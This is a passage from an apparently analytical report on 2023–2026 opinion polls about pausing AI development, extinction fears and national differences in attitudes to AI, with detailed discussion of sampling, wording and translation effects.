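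Accounting for weighting raises the threshold again. POLITICO's published margin of 2.2 points doesn't seem to account for unequal weights, whereas CBS News reported 2.7 points for an American survey of nearly the same size. If each country's margin is 2.7 points, the margin for a difference between two countries becomes 3.8 points, and the stricter threshold for 15 pairs becomes 5.7, the same as the gap between Britain and Germany. That gap probably reflects a real difference, but the evidence doesn't firmly establish it.

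Some of the gaps in support for continuing are more reliable. Support was 9.2 points higher in Spain and 8.7 points higher in Germany than in the United States, and both gaps exceed the strictest threshold, which is about 5.5 points with both corrections. France, Canada, Britain and the United States were within 2.8 points of one another, a difference that chance could explain.

All of these calculations assume that the samples behave like random ones, so they are too optimistic for opt-in panels. *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026) lists the traits that Public First used to weight a British poll in August: region, social grade (a classification based on occupation), and age combined with gender. None of these measures how someone feels about technology, so similar weighting in September would not have removed a surplus of technology enthusiasts.

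A bias of this kind distorts a comparison only when it differs between the two countries, because equal biases cancel out. If the British panel matched the British public exactly but the German panel understated German support for a pause by 3 points, the true gap would be 2.7 points instead of 5.7, and more interviews would not reveal the error.

### Extinction, competition and the laboratories' warnings

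Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to Clubic, the share was 62.3% in France and clearly lower in Germany and Spain. Germany and Spain had the least fear of extinction and the most support for continuing AI development, as one would expect if people answered both questions seriously.

The phrase "at least moderate" covers very different beliefs. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The average for "almost certainly" across all six countries was 12%, so the other five averaged about 11%. Americans were no more eager for a pause than Britons, but an unusually large minority of them held the most extreme view.

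Not everyone who fears extinction supports a pause. In the United States, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose the pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but wanted to continue or couldn't decide. Some of them may think the benefits are worth the risk, or that a pause would fail because other countries would ignore it.

On a separate question about competition, 53% of people in both Britain and Canada said they would put safety first in AI, even if that meant falling behind other countries and giving up a technological advantage. This question provides better evidence than most about an AI race, because its wording includes what a country could lose by being cautious. Nearly half of Trump voters took the opposite view about the United States.

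Americans who accept falling behind would give up more, though, because the United States has the leading laboratories, a position that Britain and Canada do not hold. The European Union has almost no developers of the most capable models, and its main candidate is the French company Mistral, according to topontiki.gr. A Briton and an American who care equally about safety could therefore reasonably answer this question differently. The question is also about relative progress, so agreeing doesn't amount to supporting a halt.

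Public First also asked whether AI laboratory employees who warn that AI will kill everyone believe it, or are using the warnings to market their products. People in all six countries tended to think the employees were sincere, though Trump voters suspected marketing more often than Harris voters did. These answers suggest that the warnings could influence opinion. Public First interviewed people only days after the best-known warnings, so support for a pause may have been temporarily high. This would affect overall support more than the differences between countries, unless the news reached some countries more than others. The warnings came mostly from American companies and in English, which might have raised the figures in Britain and Canada, but French respondents were about as worried as British ones.

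### Britain

An Opinium poll in the same month found that 37% of Britons favoured a pause until safeguards are stronger and 18% favoured stopping development altogether. If these were alternative answers to one question, 55% wanted some kind of halt, about 4 points more than in the POLITICO poll, which used different wording.

POLITICO's 51% may include people who wanted a permanent end to AI development. Its question offered nothing stronger than a pause, so they had to choose that or say they didn't know. Of the 55% in the Opinium poll, about a third (18 / 55) wanted to stop for good and the rest wanted to wait for better safeguards. If POLITICO's British respondents resembled Opinium's, about 17 of the 51 points came from people who would have gone further than a pause. The 51% would also include some who wanted only a slowdown, as POLITICO's figure for the United States probably does.

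The share of Britons who would accept falling behind, 53%, lies between the two halt figures. The three questions describe the choice very differently, so their similar results are some evidence that about half the British public leans towards caution even when given a reason against it. A more persuasive question could still produce a much higher figure.

YouGov's British survey of September 2026 reported growing worry about AI's impact. YouGov had also polled on AI in January 2025, according to its *Survey results*, for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Any difference between that poll and Opinium's or POLITICO's could come from the sponsor's choice of questions, the wording, 20 months of news about AI, or some combination of these.

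### Two German polls in one week

German support for a pause was 45% or 64% in mid-September, depending on the question. YouGov interviewed 2,161 eligible voters from 11 to 14 September for a politics briefing of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), published by the Protestant news site evangelisch.de, reported that 64% supported temporarily stopping the development of especially powerful systems if experts seriously doubt that the risks can be controlled, while 20% opposed it and 17% didn't know.

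| Poll in Germany, September 2026 | For a pause | Against a pause, or for continuing | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 11–14 September | 64% | 20% | 17% |
| Public First, 13–15 September | 45% | 39% | 16% |

The polls' dates overlap and their unsure shares are almost identical, so neither can explain the 19-point gap. YouGov's sample left out adults who can't vote, but their views would have to be very different from those of eligible voters to move the result that far. The likely cause is that YouGov asked respondents to suppose that experts seriously doubt whether the risks can be controlled, which makes a pause easy to defend. Public First let respondents judge the danger themselves, reminded them of the benefits of continuing, and tied the pause to the claim that AI is already good enough.

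The two results are compatible because YouGov measured support for a rule about when to stop, while Public First measured whether people already wanted to stop. Someone who thinks the experts are divided, or who hasn't followed the argument, can support a pause if there are serious doubts and still prefer to continue for now.

On POLITICO's question, support for a pause was about 6 points lower in Germany than in Britain, a difference less than a third the size of the gap between the two German polls. Comparing YouGov's 64% for Germany with POLITICO's 51% for Britain would wrongly suggest that support was 13 points higher in Germany. In the United States, support for a pause differed by 20 points between the Data for Progress and POLITICO polls of that month, nearly the same as the gap in Germany. If British opinion is as sensitive to wording, around 70% of Britons would favour a pause when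 asked a question like YouGov's.

In the YouGov poll, support was 61% among AfD (far-right) voters, 63% among CDU/CSU (conservative) voters, 67% among Left voters, 70% among Social Democrat voters and 72% among Green voters. This 11-point range is slightly narrower than the 14-point gap between Trump and Harris voters, but the two questions differ. The YouGov question was about a temporary stop, although Evangelisch.de's summary describes the result as support for slowing AI down.

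Two months later Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, found even higher agreement with a milder proposal. In its *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), 92% want an emergency off switch for all AI systems. Almost half fear that AI could wipe out humanity, yet a majority sees AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. Those two groups might barely overlap, but most of the optimists must also want the off switch, and at least 42% of Germans (92 plus 50, minus 100) hold both views. As an industry association, Bitkom has an interest in publicising that optimism, and its members could keep developing AI with an off switch in place.

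### English-speaking and continental publics

Surveys about AI's present effects show a wider divide than the POLITICO poll does on a pause. The pollster Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries how AI is affecting society. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said the effects were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

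YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* also found this pattern. Respondents in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more likely to be negative about AI than those in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Because a different pollster found the pattern in a different set of countries, neither Mandate's wording nor its choice of countries is likely to fully explain it.

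The countries divided differently on a pause. French responses were close to those in Britain, Canada and the United States on both extinction and support for continuing, and only Germany and Spain differed. People in France may be less likely than Americans to say that AI is already doing harm, but about as likely to fear what it could do later.

Local experience is one thing that could make opinion about present effects differ more between countries than support for a pause. People judge present effects partly from changes at work or in the news, which can vary from country to country. The possible dangers of much more powerful AI are the same for everybody, and in September 2026 people in all six countries were hearing about them from the same few companies.

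A second reason is that the polls offered different answer options. Mandate's respondents could call AI's effects neutral, and Social Europe reports that positive and neutral answers dominated among progressive voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. POLITICO's question about a pause offered "don't know" but no neutral answer. A Spaniard who thought AI had done neither good nor harm so far could still choose a pause as a precaution.

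The gap on a pause is also small partly because more Americans were unsure. Support for pausing was about 1 point higher in the United States than in Spain, but support for continuing was more than 9 points lower. Among people who took a side, 61% of Americans and 54% of Spaniards wanted a pause, a gap of 7 points. That is still smaller than the 15-point gap in Mandate between Americans and continental Europeans, but the seven continental countries in that survey include Hungary and Poland, where Public First did not ask its question.

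People also seem to favour rules for AI whether or not they have complaints about it now. For its *European Political Monthly* in 2025, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether effective regulation or encouraging AI development mattered more. Majorities of 55% to 73% put regulation first. The survey followed that February's AI summit in Paris, where European leaders called for less regulation and more investment. These majorities show why people who see little harm today might still choose a pause when the only alternative is to carry on, but they are not evidence of support for a halt in Italy, Poland or the Netherlands.

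Social Europe's article argues that geography shapes attitudes to AI more than ideology does, and that left-wing hostility to AI is Anglo-American rather than European. Up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain call AI harmful. In Germany, however, Green and Social Democratic voters supported a pause more than conservative and far-right voters did. The left's greater concern about present harm may be limited to English-speaking countries, but its greater caution about future development also appears in Germany.

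### Fear ahead of experience

One interpretation of these polls is that people fear AI because they have heard alarming predictions and have not used it enough to know its benefits. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, called the POLITICO results a typical technology panic, in which people fear the future a great deal although there are few harms today. His evidence was that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain had rarely or never used AI. He expects the fear to ease as people gain experience with AI, according to Digi24.

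Chilson also said that most people have not felt the benefits of AI. His figure doesn't establish this, because if a third of a country rarely or never uses AI, two-thirds use it more often. And half of the Americans in Mandate's survey said that AI's effects are already negative. They may be mistaken, but they were not describing a fear of the future.

If experience reduces fear, countries where people use AI more should show more support for continuing. Spain fits this pattern, as it had the highest support for continuing and was the only country where fewer than a third of people rarely or never use AI. Xataka rightly warns that this doesn't show that one causes the other.

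Germany doesn't fit the pattern of higher AI use going with higher support for continuing. Its support was within half a point of Spain's, yet at least a third of Germans rarely or never use AI. In a separate YouGov survey, 45% of Germans said they never use it for work. The survey also found that 29% of adults in Spain, 28% in Canada and 27% in the United States use AI at work weekly. Support for continuing was 39.8% in Spain, 33.0% in Canada and 30.6% in the United States. The three countries rank in the same order on both measures, but the 2-point gap in use between Spain and the United States is too small to account for the 9-point gap in support. The YouGov figures also include adults without a job, so they partly reflect how many people work.

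Comparisons within countries fit Chilson's view better. YouGov found that men and younger people are much more likely to use AI. In the German YouGov poll, 24% of men and 16% of women opposed a pause, and support for it tended to rise with age. So the groups that use AI more were less supportive of a pause. But men and women, and young and old, may view risk differently for reasons unrelated to AI. A proper test would compare users and non-users of the same age, sex and education, and ideally follow the same people as they begin to use AI.

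Use can also spread without producing trust, as in Germany, where the Ipsos AI Monitor (2026) reports that a majority uses AI but doesn't trust it. In any case, experience with current products may not settle the question POLITICO asked, because a pause concerns systems more powerful than those people now use. Finding a chatbot helpful tells someone very little about whether its developers could control a far more capable successor, and a bad experience with one is equally weak evidence that a later system would be dangerous.

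## Why Asian publics report more optimism about AI

Outside Europe and North America, pollsters have mostly asked how people feel about AI in general, and answers in parts of Asia differ greatly from those in the West. In November 2025 the communications firm Edelman found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. This 55-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. It could reflect real differences in opinion, differences in who answers surveys, or differences in what people mean by "trust".

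### What the worldwide surveys asked

Ipsos's annual AI Monitor asks people whether they agree that "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited". It asks separately about the same statement with "nervous" instead of "excited", so a person can agree with both. The 2025 edition surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In the 2026 Monitor, 83% of people in China said they were excited, as did 76% in Indonesia and 74% in South Korea.

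The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, by telephone in Japan, South Korea and most of Europe and face to face in India and Indonesia. It surveyed Americans in June and did not survey China or Singapore.

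Questions vary more in surveys about trust. A United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) study found that 83% of people in China and 65% in Japan trust AI, according to The Star's *Study* (2025). For *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. To measure trust at work, they asked whether employees rely on what AI tools produce and are comfortable giving them information.

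People in different countries can have different products in mind when they answer the same question about trust in AI. Public First found that people trust AI models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. If that also holds in China, which the poll didn't cover, a Chinese and an American respondent who both say they trust AI may be judging different companies. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting whether people in more than 40 countries trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing", but those answers don't measure trust in AI as a whole.

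In a Google-funded survey of 21 countries, Ipsos (2026) asked respondents whether to prioritize advancing science, medicine and other fields or protecting industries through regulation. In a 15-country poll published in June 2026, Public First asked whether AI would make things better or worse for respondents, for society and for the next generation (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, POLITICO).

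The table lists the figures that can be compared directly. Each column comes from a single survey question, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Country | More concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) | More excited than concerned (Pew, 2025) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew, 2025) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Stanford HAI) | Excited by AI products (Ipsos, 2026) | Nervous about AI products (Ipsos, 2026) |
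|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | – | – | – | 83% | – |
| India | 19% | 16% | 89% | – | 79% | 63% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 14% | 74% | 76% | 76% | – |
| Singapore | – | – | – | 81% | 61% | 58% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 55% | – | 74% | – |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 41% | – | – | – |
| United States | 50% | 10% | 44% | 31% | – | – |
| Britain | 39% | 13% | 57% | – | – | – |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 70% | – | – | – |
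| France | 35% | 15% | 47% | – | – | – |

### Less worried, but not always more excited

Asia's lead in excitement about AI is much smaller in the Pew figures. Between 14% and 22% of people in the four Asian countries were more excited than concerned, compared with 13% to 17% in Britain, France and Germany. The samples outside the United States averaged about 1,200 people, so chance could explain most of these differences. Israel and South Korea were the only countries of the 25 where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

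Countries differ more clearly in how worried people are. In India, Japan and South Korea, between 16% and 28% of people were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% in Britain and 50% in the United States. But Germany was closer to Japan than to Britain or the United States. Germans were no more worried than the Japanese, and slightly less worried than Indonesians.

Much of the contrast between Pew and Ipsos comes from the form of the question. In the 2026 Ipsos results, 79% of Indians were excited and 63% were nervous, so at least 42% were both (79 plus 63, minus 100). On Pew's question, many of these people would fall into the "equally" group, which made up 39% of all Indian respondents and 53% of those who gave an answer (39 / 74).

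The same Ipsos results vary so much within the region that a regional average would describe none of these countries well. Thais answered much as Indians did, with 77% excited about AI and 61% nervous. In Singapore the two figures are nearly equal, at 61% and 58%. In Australia and New Zealand, which Ipsos places in the same regional group, 36% and 40% are excited and about two-thirds are nervous.

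South Korea and Japan are both rich East Asian democracies, but their publics view AI differently. South Koreans are highly enthusiastic on the Ipsos question and the least worried people in the Pew survey. Japanese respondents are calm but less enthusiastic, with 55% telling Pew that they were equally concerned and excited and only 16% that they were mainly excited. Yet in the UNDP result, Japan is an exception among rich countries for its trust in AI. Japan's apparent optimism therefore depends on whether pollsters ask about trust, excitement or worry.

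Opinions within a country also change. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2 points. Dahlkamp reports that in Public First's polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to make society better fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2026, while the share who expect it to make society worse rose from 34% to 40%. He also reports that belief in AI's benefits has persisted in Singapore and India. So part of the 2026 gap between those two countries and the United States comes from a recent decline in American optimism.

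### Trust in government

People who expect their government to control AI have less reason to worry about it. Stanford HAI's figures give some support to this explanation. 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% across countries and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country.

Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between the share of people who trust their country to regulate AI and the share who are mainly concerned about AI is −0.51, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Differences in trust could therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in concern (0.51 squared is 0.26). The result depends heavily on India, where 89% trust their country to regulate AI, and Greece, where 22% do. Without those two, the correlation is −0.35, and trust could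 account for about an eighth of the variation.

Japan doesn't fit the explanation. Only 41% of Japanese trust their country to regulate AI, slightly fewer than the 44% of Americans who trust theirs, but far fewer Japanese are mainly concerned about AI. South Koreans trust their country about as much as Britons do but are less than half as likely to be mainly concerned. Australia is an exception in the other direction, since 65% of Australians trust their country to regulate AI but 49% are mainly concerned.

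Trust in regulators and enthusiasm about AI are correlated within countries. Poushter and colleagues found that 66% of South Koreans who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 40% of those who were mainly concerned. The figures were 52% and 32% in Japan, and 81% and 69% in Indonesia. Confidence in regulators could make people enthusiastic about AI, but people who like AI may also assume it will be easy to regulate.

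### Economic growth

Adults in many Asian countries have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived, and may expect the same from AI. Ipsos concluded in 2025, in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". Public First's poll fits this view. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that people in Nigeria were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while those in the United States and Canada were the most negative. They link the optimism in developing countries to expectations of growth and wider opportunity.

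That pattern does not hold for Brazil in every survey. In the Pew survey a year earlier, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited, almost the same shares as among Americans. Opinion may have changed in a year, but the surveys also asked different things. A person can expect AI to help Brazilian society on balance and still feel uneasy about having more of it in daily life.

In Japan, older people worry more about AI than younger people, even though they are the ones who experienced rapid economic growth as adults. Pew found that 38% of Japanese aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 14% of those under 35. Japan's economy boomed until about 1990 and has grown slowly since, so if living through growth produced optimism, the older group should be less worried. Older people worry more in most countries, but Japan's gap of 24 points is wider than Germany's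 15. Growth may still explain attitudes in India or Vietnam, where it is recent, but it doesn't explain why the Japanese worry less than Americans.

### Personal use and news coverage

Workplace use of AI appears to be much higher in some Asian countries than in the West. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, more than 80% of employees in India and China used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. Trust in AI was also higher in the countries where employees used it most. But Stanford HAI points out that these figures conflict with data on whole populations, in which richer countries use AI more. The Indian figure describes employees who answer online surveys, a small part of the country's population.

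Hearing more about AI also goes with greater enthusiasm within South Korea, but not across countries. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In the United States, 47% had heard a lot and half were mainly concerned, while in India 14% had heard a lot and 19% were mainly concerned. Using AI may help explain why some South Koreans are more enthusiastic than others, but not why South Koreans as a group worry less than Americans. Frequent use doesn't require much understanding. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, found that two-thirds of people used AI regularly, while about half didn't feel they understood it.

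News coverage is harder to assess. In Japan, 53% of respondents had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in the Pew survey, so optimism there is unlikely to come from not having heard the warnings. What they heard could still be more favourable in tone than in the United States. Testing that requires measuring both coverage and opinion in the same countries.

Media coverage is a plausible but so far untested explanation for why Asian publics report more optimism about AI. A 2026 study by the media-analysis firm CARMA combines 6,006 articles from 45 markets with interviews in 19 of them, including China, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. But it has only about 130 articles per market, and most of its national samples have 300 people, for which the margin of error would be 5.7 points even if the sample were random. A match between coverage and opinion also wouldn't show which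 came first, since editors may choose stories that fit what their readers already believe.

### Who answers online surveys

Online surveys reach only people who use the internet and have joined a panel. This excludes many people in India and Indonesia but relatively few in Japan or South Korea. Stanford HAI warns that the Melbourne and KPMG sample can over-represent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies. The imbalance in Nigeria was large enough that the study may overstate workers' contact with AI.

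The researchers report that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education, which makes it less likely that young graduates alone produce the gap. These controls don't account for other ways in which panel members differ, such as living in a city or being comfortable with technology.

Pew's face-to-face interviews show how many people an online panel can miss. In India 35% had heard nothing at all about AI and another 19% gave no answer, which leaves 46% who had heard at least a little. In Indonesia 54% had heard at least a little, and in the United States 95%. Suppose that Ipsos's figures describe only the people who have heard of AI, and that nobody else is excited about it. The share of all adults who are excited would then be:

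India: 0.79 × 0.46 = 0.36, or 36%

Indonesia: 0.76 × 0.54 = 0.41, or 41%

These figures are rough, and awareness has probably risen since Pew's interviews in early 2025. But they show that a survey of internet users could double the apparent enthusiasm of a country like India. They don't imply that Indians are pessimistic about AI, because people who have never heard of it aren't worried about it either. Online samples in such countries can overstate both excitement and concern, and understate the number of people with no opinion.

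Sampling explains much less in South Korea. Pew interviewed people there by telephone and still found the lowest level of concern in its survey. Pew's survey did not include China, so it remains unclear how much sampling explains there.

### Agreement, scales and translation

Ipsos's agree-disagree format invites acquiescence. If Indians simply agree with more statements than Australians do, they will look more excited without being so. The "nervous" statement provides a check, because the same habit should raise agreement with it too. Subtracting nervousness from excitement removes the effect, provided that it adds equally to both:

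India: 79 − 63 = 16

Australia: 36 − 67 = −31

The two countries differ by 43 points on excitement alone and by 47 points after the subtraction, so this kind of acquiescence doesn't account for India's higher score.

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that Japanese respondents have some of the lowest rates of agreement across Ipsos's statements. People who agree with few statements of any kind will score low on both excitement and nervousness, so their low excitement can look like pessimism. Japan looks more positive when respondents have to choose between two predictions. More than 60% of respondents in Japan, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs. Response style is probably one reason Japan appears pessimistic in some rankings and optimistic in others.

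Pew asked each person how much they trusted several governments to regulate AI, so the answers help to show whether people favoured or avoided the ends of the scale. Respondents in both India and Japan used the whole scale when they had a strong view. In India, 71% had "a lot" of trust in their own country, but only 9% had a lot in the European Union. In Japan, just 7% had a lot of trust in their own country and 7% had none at all, but 39% had no trust at all in China. Other influences, such as national pride or reluctance to criticise the government to an interviewer at the door, could still have affected the Indian figure.

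Translation can also shift the answers. A translator may have to render "excited" with a word closer to "pleased" or one closer to "agitated". "Concerned" can mean anything from mildly interested to seriously worried. Survey organisations often check for this by having a second translator translate the questionnaire back into the original language without seeing the original. This catches mistakes in meaning but can miss differences in strength. For instance, a milder word for "concerned" would increase the number of people who say they are more concerned than excited.

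China scores high on questions that use quite different words, so a single badly translated word can't explain the results. People there report more trust in AI and more excitement about it, and 78% expect it to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. A general tendency to give favourable answers could still affect all of these responses.

### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can correct for differences in how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same hypothetical cases. Gary King and colleagues demonstrated this in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), using a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. Answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans did, which was hard to believe because Mexican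 voters had recently removed a party that had governed for about seven decades, while China had no competitive national elections.

Respondents also rated how much political say several imaginary people had, each described in a short text called an anchoring vignette. All of them lacked clean drinking water. The person with the most say was a woman whose neighbours supported an opposition candidate who had promised to fix the problem and was likely to win. The person with the least was Moses, who could not vote, thought that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. Since everyone reads the same description of Moses, national differences in his rating show how people in each country use the scale.

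A small example with invented numbers shows how the correction works. The scale runs from 1 (no say) to 5 (unlimited say).

| Respondent | Rating of own say | Rating of Moses | Own say compared with Moses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China | 3 | 4 | Less |
| In Mexico | 2 | 1 | More |

In the raw answers, the Chinese respondent reports more political say than the Mexican respondent, 3 against 2. But the Chinese respondent ranks below a man who cannot vote by their own ratings, while the Mexican respondent ranks above him, so the correction reverses the order. King and colleagues found such a reversal in real data. When they compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of the vignettes, Mexicans had more political say than the Chinese, many of whom put themselves below Moses, the vignette character with the least say.

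Using several vignettes gives a finer scale. A self-rating can fall below the lowest vignette, match it, fall between it and the next, and so on, so J vignettes produce 2J + 1 possible ranks, or 11 for five vignettes.

The method assumes that each person applies the same standard to themselves and to the people in the vignettes, and that respondents everywhere understand the vignettes in the same way. The second assumption could fail if, for example, being unable to vote seemed normal in one country and outrageous in another.

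An AI survey could include a vignette about a woman who uses a chatbot every day, expects it to save her time and worries a little that it will replace her, and ask respondents how excited she is. If people in China called her "very excited" and Germans called her "somewhat excited", the raw figures would exaggerate the difference between the two countries. None of the worldwide surveys compared here has published a correction based on vignettes, so nobody knows how much of the gap between China and the West it would remove. Vignettes cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample or for people hiding their views, which is a particular concern in China.

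### What optimism implies about a halt

Ipsos asks about products and services, and Pew asks about AI in daily life, so people can welcome these uses of AI and still oppose building superintelligence. Even in Public First's survey, where respondents in many countries were optimistic, Zhang and Johnson report that many named scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

A public that worries relatively little about AI can still lean towards a pause, as Germany's does. Germans and Japanese gave Pew almost identical answers, with 29% of Germans and 28% of Japanese mainly concerned, and 17% and 16% mainly excited. Yet in POLITICO's six-country poll of September 2026, 45% of Germans chose a pause and 39% chose to continue. Japanese respondents might answer differently, but Japan's low level of worry is not enough to infer that they would oppose a pause.

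Germany and the United States also differed much more in general worry about AI than in support for a halt. Americans were 21 points more likely than Germans to be mainly concerned, but their support for a pause was only 3 points higher, or 8 points among people who took a side. The two surveys took place more than a year apart, and opinion may have changed after the incidents of summer 2026.

People can be excited about AI and still want restrictions, as India shows. Stanford HAI reports that when the Google-funded survey made people choose, an average of 58% across countries preferred advancing science, medicine and other fields, and 41% preferred protecting industries through regulation. Indians and South Africans were the only publics to prefer protection, Indians by 54% to 46%, although other surveys show Indians among the most excited about AI. South Koreans preferred advancement by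 70% to 30%. Protecting industries is different from halting AI, so the result doesn't directly measure support for a pause, but it is another reason to consider the two optimistic publics separately.

Trust in government could raise or lower support for a halt. Singaporeans who believe their government will regulate AI well may see no need to stop its development. They may also be more willing than Americans to let a government impose a pause, because they expect it to use the power responsibly. A survey that measures only trust can't distinguish between these possibilities.

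No published survey in India, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore or South Korea appears to include a question about whether people support a pause or a ban on advanced AI. Public First's June 2026 poll covered all of these countries except South Korea, but its reported results contain no such question. The firm asked about a pause three months later in a poll for POLITICO, but only in Europe and North America.

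## What surveys show about Chinese support for a halt

Only two surveys appear to have asked people in China whether they support a halt. The first took place in April 2023, days after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the second in April 2024, among students at two elite universities. Both found less support for a pause than American polls did. But neither sample represents the Chinese population, and both surveys took place long before the incidents that preceded the Western polls of September 2026.

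### The 2023 survey on the open letter

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) presents the results of an anonymous online questionnaire that 566 people had completed by 4 April 2023. The Center is a Beijing research organisation run by the AI researcher Zeng Yi. It asked what people thought of the letter's proposal and published these answers (the numbers of people follow from the percentages):

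| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Supports a six-month pause on all research into large AI models | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Does not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not explained | 6.88% | 39 |

The 27.4% that commentators usually quote leaves out 32 people who wanted a broader pause than the letter called for. With them included, 33% supported some kind of pause, slightly more than the 31% who opposed one.

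The respondents came from most Chinese provinces, but they weren't representative of the public. Only four months after the release of ChatGPT, 92% already knew about large AI models and 85% had used products based on them. The Center grouped respondents by professional field, such as AI research, healthcare, psychology and the humanities, but doesn't say how it recruited them. People who followed the debate over the letter may have been more likely to take part.

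Among respondents who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause. The published percentages suggest this group had about 70 people, so excluding them would raise support for either kind of pause only from 33% to about 34%. The bigger problem is that the other respondents also knew far more about AI than most people in China.

Supporters of a pause wrote that they feared misuse, unemployment, loss of control and threats to human existence, and that nobody yet had an effective way to regulate AI. Those who opposed a pause or doubted it would work said AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, that development and governance can go together, or that a real stop is impossible. Some thought the models were overrated and the worries therefore meaningless.

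Far more people supported rules than a pause. Of all respondents, 91% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services, including 83% of those who opposed the pause. The question included no argument against such a framework, so respondents' tendency to agree may have raised the figure. Still, the pattern resembles that in AIPI's 2026 survey of American voters, most of whom preferred guardrails to a ban.

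### The 2024 survey of elite students

Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) surveyed 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited through Treehole, a pair of online platforms, each open only to current students of one of the universities, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). To receive the money, students had to provide their ID on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. About 60% of respondents were men, which the researchers believe is close to the share at the two universities.

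When asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months in the development of large-scale AI systems, 35% of the students supported it, 43% opposed it and 21% were neutral or uncertain. The word "worldwide" may have raised support by removing the common objection that other countries would carry on.

In China too, optimism about AI is compatible with support for a halt. In the same student survey, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society and 7% disagreed. Since 35% supported a pause, at least 15% must have held both views (80 plus 35, minus 100), or more than four in ten of the pause's supporters. The minimum overlap was larger in 2023, when 86% of the Center's respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society and 33% wanted some kind of pause. At least 19% gave both answers, which is more than half of those who wanted a pause.

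Support for regulation was also high, with 85% agreeing that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreeing. Corvino and Li note that a November 2022 US poll by Harris and MITRE found a similar figure, 82%.

The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. Questions about AI alone suggest that the two groups differ more. Among the students, 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race and 64% disagreed, while 44% of Americans in a 2023 YouGov poll called extinction caused by AI at least somewhat likely. Part of that gap could come from the wording, because the students rated their agreement and the Americans rated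 a likelihood.

Chinese students were calmer than Americans on some questions, but they worried more about AI's effects on their own daily lives. Corvino and Li asked about this using Rethink Priorities' exact wording, in translation, and 49% of the students reported little or no worry, compared with 72% of the Americans. Counting all the neutral students as unworried would raise the students' figure only to 69%. The students answered a year later, after AI had spread further, which may explain why they were more worried.

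### Comparing 27.4% with 58–61%

Commentators often compare the 27.4% in China with the 58% to 61% of Americans who supported a pause in YouGov's polls that spring. The gap is 31 to 34 points, but the two surveys differ in much more than the country:

- **Answer options.** The Chinese questionnaire divided supporters between two kinds of pause and let people say that a pause wouldn't work. YouGov asked Americans whether they supported or opposed one pause.
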